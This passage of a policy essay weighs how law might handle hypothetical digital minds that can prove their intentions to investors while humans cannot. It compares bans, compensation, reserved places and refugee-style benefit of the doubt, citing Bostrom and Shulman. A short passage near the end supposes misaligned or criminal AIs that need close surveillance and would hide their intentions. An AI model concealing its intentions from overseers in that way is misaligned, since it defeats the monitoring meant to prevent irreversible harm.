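The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 shows how thorough such a ban has to be. It bars most private employers from asking workers or applicants to take a lie detector test, from accepting or using the results, and from punishing anyone who refuses. An honest applicant therefore can't start the unraveling by volunteering for a test. The law exempts government employers and, under certain conditions, allows tests by security firms, drug companies and employers investigating a theft.

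The polygraph is an easier case than the venture because polygraph results are often wrong. Banning the test takes little reliable evidence away from honest applicants, and it protects those who would have been wrongly labeled as liars. A ban on accurate proofs of intention would take far more evidence away from honest people.

Social norms can sometimes partly replace a ban. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that made SAT scores optional. Black and female applicants were more likely than others to withhold reasonably good scores, perhaps because they thought the test was unfair. Digital minds might come to see proofs of intention as unfair too. But Peppet doubts that norms will hold where the information is worth a lot of money, as it would be here.

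### Requiring another route for people who can't prove anything

A rule could leave proofs unrestricted and require investors to offer a different test to anyone with a certificate of inability. If all 30 unable applicants had a certificate that nobody could fake, the investor would value them at 0.5, and they would gain 5 units. The 30 digital minds that had been hiding among them would bear the loss, while the investor and the better digital minds would lose nothing.

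A certificate gets the engineer only the human average, so the alternative test matters most when the threshold is high. Suppose each human does a small trial project, and 80% of those worth more than 0.7 pass, as do 10% of the rest. About nine would pass, and their average worth would be 0.74, enough to meet a threshold of 0.7 that no human could meet before.

The investor would gain only about 0.35 units from this, or 0.01 per trial. If a trial cost him more than that, he wouldn't offer one voluntarily. Under the rule, he might make the trial slow or hopelessly difficult, so a regulator would have to check how many people pass and how they later perform. The rule also doesn't help humans who can't get a certificate, and digital minds could borrow other people's certificates.

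Refugee law has long dealt with people who can't be expected to have proof, since someone who flees in a hurry may leave without documents. Under the UN refugee agency's handbook for deciding asylum claims, the examiner shares the work of establishing the facts. Once the examiner has checked the available evidence, the applicant should get the benefit of the doubt if her account is coherent, plausible and consistent with known facts.

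Under the handbook, applicants who lack evidence must still make a genuine effort to provide it and explain what is missing. In the venture, a similar rule would excuse the engineer from proving her intentions, but she would still have to supply references and answer questions. The rule wouldn't excuse a digital mind that could easily produce a proof.

Mistakes also have different consequences in asylum and investment decisions. If wrongly refusing a refugee is nine times as bad as wrongly accepting someone, an examiner should accept any claim that has more than a 10% chance of being true. If wrongly accepting a partner is four times as bad as wrongly refusing one, an investor should require more than an 80% chance that the partner is trustworthy. Giving the benefit of the doubt therefore makes more sense for housing or a basic bank account than for access to dangerous designs.

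### Compensating people or reserving places for them

A government could instead let investors penalise silence and compensate applicants for what they lose. If it can identify the 30 applicants who can't prove their intentions, it can give each of them about 0.17, or 5 units in total. The investor doesn't need to know who received the money. If the government can't identify them and pays everyone who is silent, more digital minds will withhold. Bringing silent applicants up to 0.5 would then take 11.25 units of public money.

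Money may not make up for exclusion from work that people value, so a government might also reserve places for humans. Suppose a venture would normally take the 27 digital minds worth more than 0.7. If it had to give three places to humans chosen at random, it would drop its three weakest digital partners, worth 0.72 on average, and lose about 0.65 units. Each human would have a one-in-ten chance of a place. The investor could evade the rule by giving the three humans no access to anything important, or by accepting humans who act as fronts for digital minds.

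Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose that society may owe compensation to AIs it restricts for public safety, and that it could save copies of these AIs and compensate them after the danger has passed. The same reasoning would support paying humans who are kept out of sensitive work because they can't prove their intentions.

They also tentatively suggest minimum shares for people, regardless of how useful they are. Everyone would have access to at least a fantastically good life, and existing humanity might control something like 10% of natural resources and wealth. Frank Pasquale (2012) reviewed Peppet's article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and similarly considers guaranteeing a social minimum instead of controlling information. If people who can't show a good profile still have health care and a decent income, an employer's suspicion does them less harm. A social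 minimum wouldn't get the engineer into the venture, but she would depend less on getting in.

The table compares the rules for the example of 120 applicants, using a continuous scale except for reserved places.

| Rule | Who gains | Who pays | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid adverse inference from silence | The unable, 5 units; able minds below 0.5, 6.25 units | The investor, 11.25 units | Investors withdraw or judge by group markers |
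| Forbid the use of proofs | The unable, 5 units; able minds below 0.5, 6.25 units | Able minds above 0.5, 11.25 units | Senders hint at their proofs in other ways |
| Require another route for the certified unable | The unable with certificates, up to 5 units | Minds that were hiding among them, up to 5 units, and whoever funds the tests | Minds borrow certificates; investors make the tests too hard |
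| Compensate the unable | The unable, 5 units | The public, 5 units, or 11.25 if every silent applicant can claim | Able minds claim to be unable |
| Reserve places | The few who get them | The investor and the applicants they displace | Investors offer token roles; humans act as fronts |

### Whether a ban on substrate discrimination would help

The engineer might appeal to the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which Bostrom and Shulman propose. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of, such as neurons or silicon.

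This would do little for her. Moral status concerns how much a being's interests matter for its own sake, and an investor can fully accept that hers matter while doubting that she will keep a bargain. She and a digital mind that can prove its intentions also differ in what they can do, so the principle may not apply to them. Bostrom and Shulman also allow beings of equal status to be treated differently for practical reasons. For example, they think the ease of copying digital minds may justify different rules about reproduction. They intend the principle mainly to stop digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste.

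Extending it from moral status to business decisions could even hurt her. If the law made an investor ignore her substrate, he would have to group her with silent digital minds, and her value would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. She needs him to consider that she is human, because that explains why she has no proof.

A narrower principle might serve her better: investors should treat applicants alike if they had the same opportunity to provide evidence and provided the same amount. It would stop an investor from excusing an opaque digital mind while refusing a human who is equally unable to prove anything. It would also let him expect more evidence from a mind that could easily provide it.

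### The case for letting receivers use proofs

Any limit on proofs has to be weighed against the harm proofs prevent. Suppose partners worth less than 0.1 would use the venture's designs to build a weapon. An investor who can check proofs could keep all of them out by dealing only with minds that prove an x above 0.1. Under a ban on proofs, one partner in ten would be that dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman expect that misaligned or criminal AIs may need close surveillance during some periods, and a rule that hid their intentions would make that surveillance harder.

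Proofs also let minds make agreements that would otherwise seem too risky. *Commitment Games*, a paper on the game theory of legible agents, makes this point about computer systems, which could become much better than people at showing others how they work. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* holds that agents can reach more efficient outcomes when they are better able to share private information and make commitments. Humans could benefit as customers or citizens even if they weren't part of the agreements.

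Fairness is also a reason to allow proofs. Under a ban, a digital mind worth 0.9 that has done nothing wrong would be valued at 0.5. It would lose more than applicants who cannot give a proof lose on average when proofs are allowed. People may also distrust digital minds simply because they are machines. A proof could be an individual mind's best defence against that prejudice, and under a ban people would judge it by the worst digital minds.

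The usual objection is that proofs expose too much. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could examine a private computer, report only whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories. If its code were public, everyone could check how it worked. Such an inspector could confirm that a mind means to keep a bargain without revealing the mind's other dealings, which would remove much of the privacy argument for a ban. Fewer minds would then refuse on principle, so fewer would be silent alongside the engineer.

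These arguments are strongest when a bad partner could do irreversible damage. They are much weaker for a landlord who asks every tenant to prove good intentions, because a deposit would cover most of what he could lose, while humans who couldn't comply would struggle to find a home.
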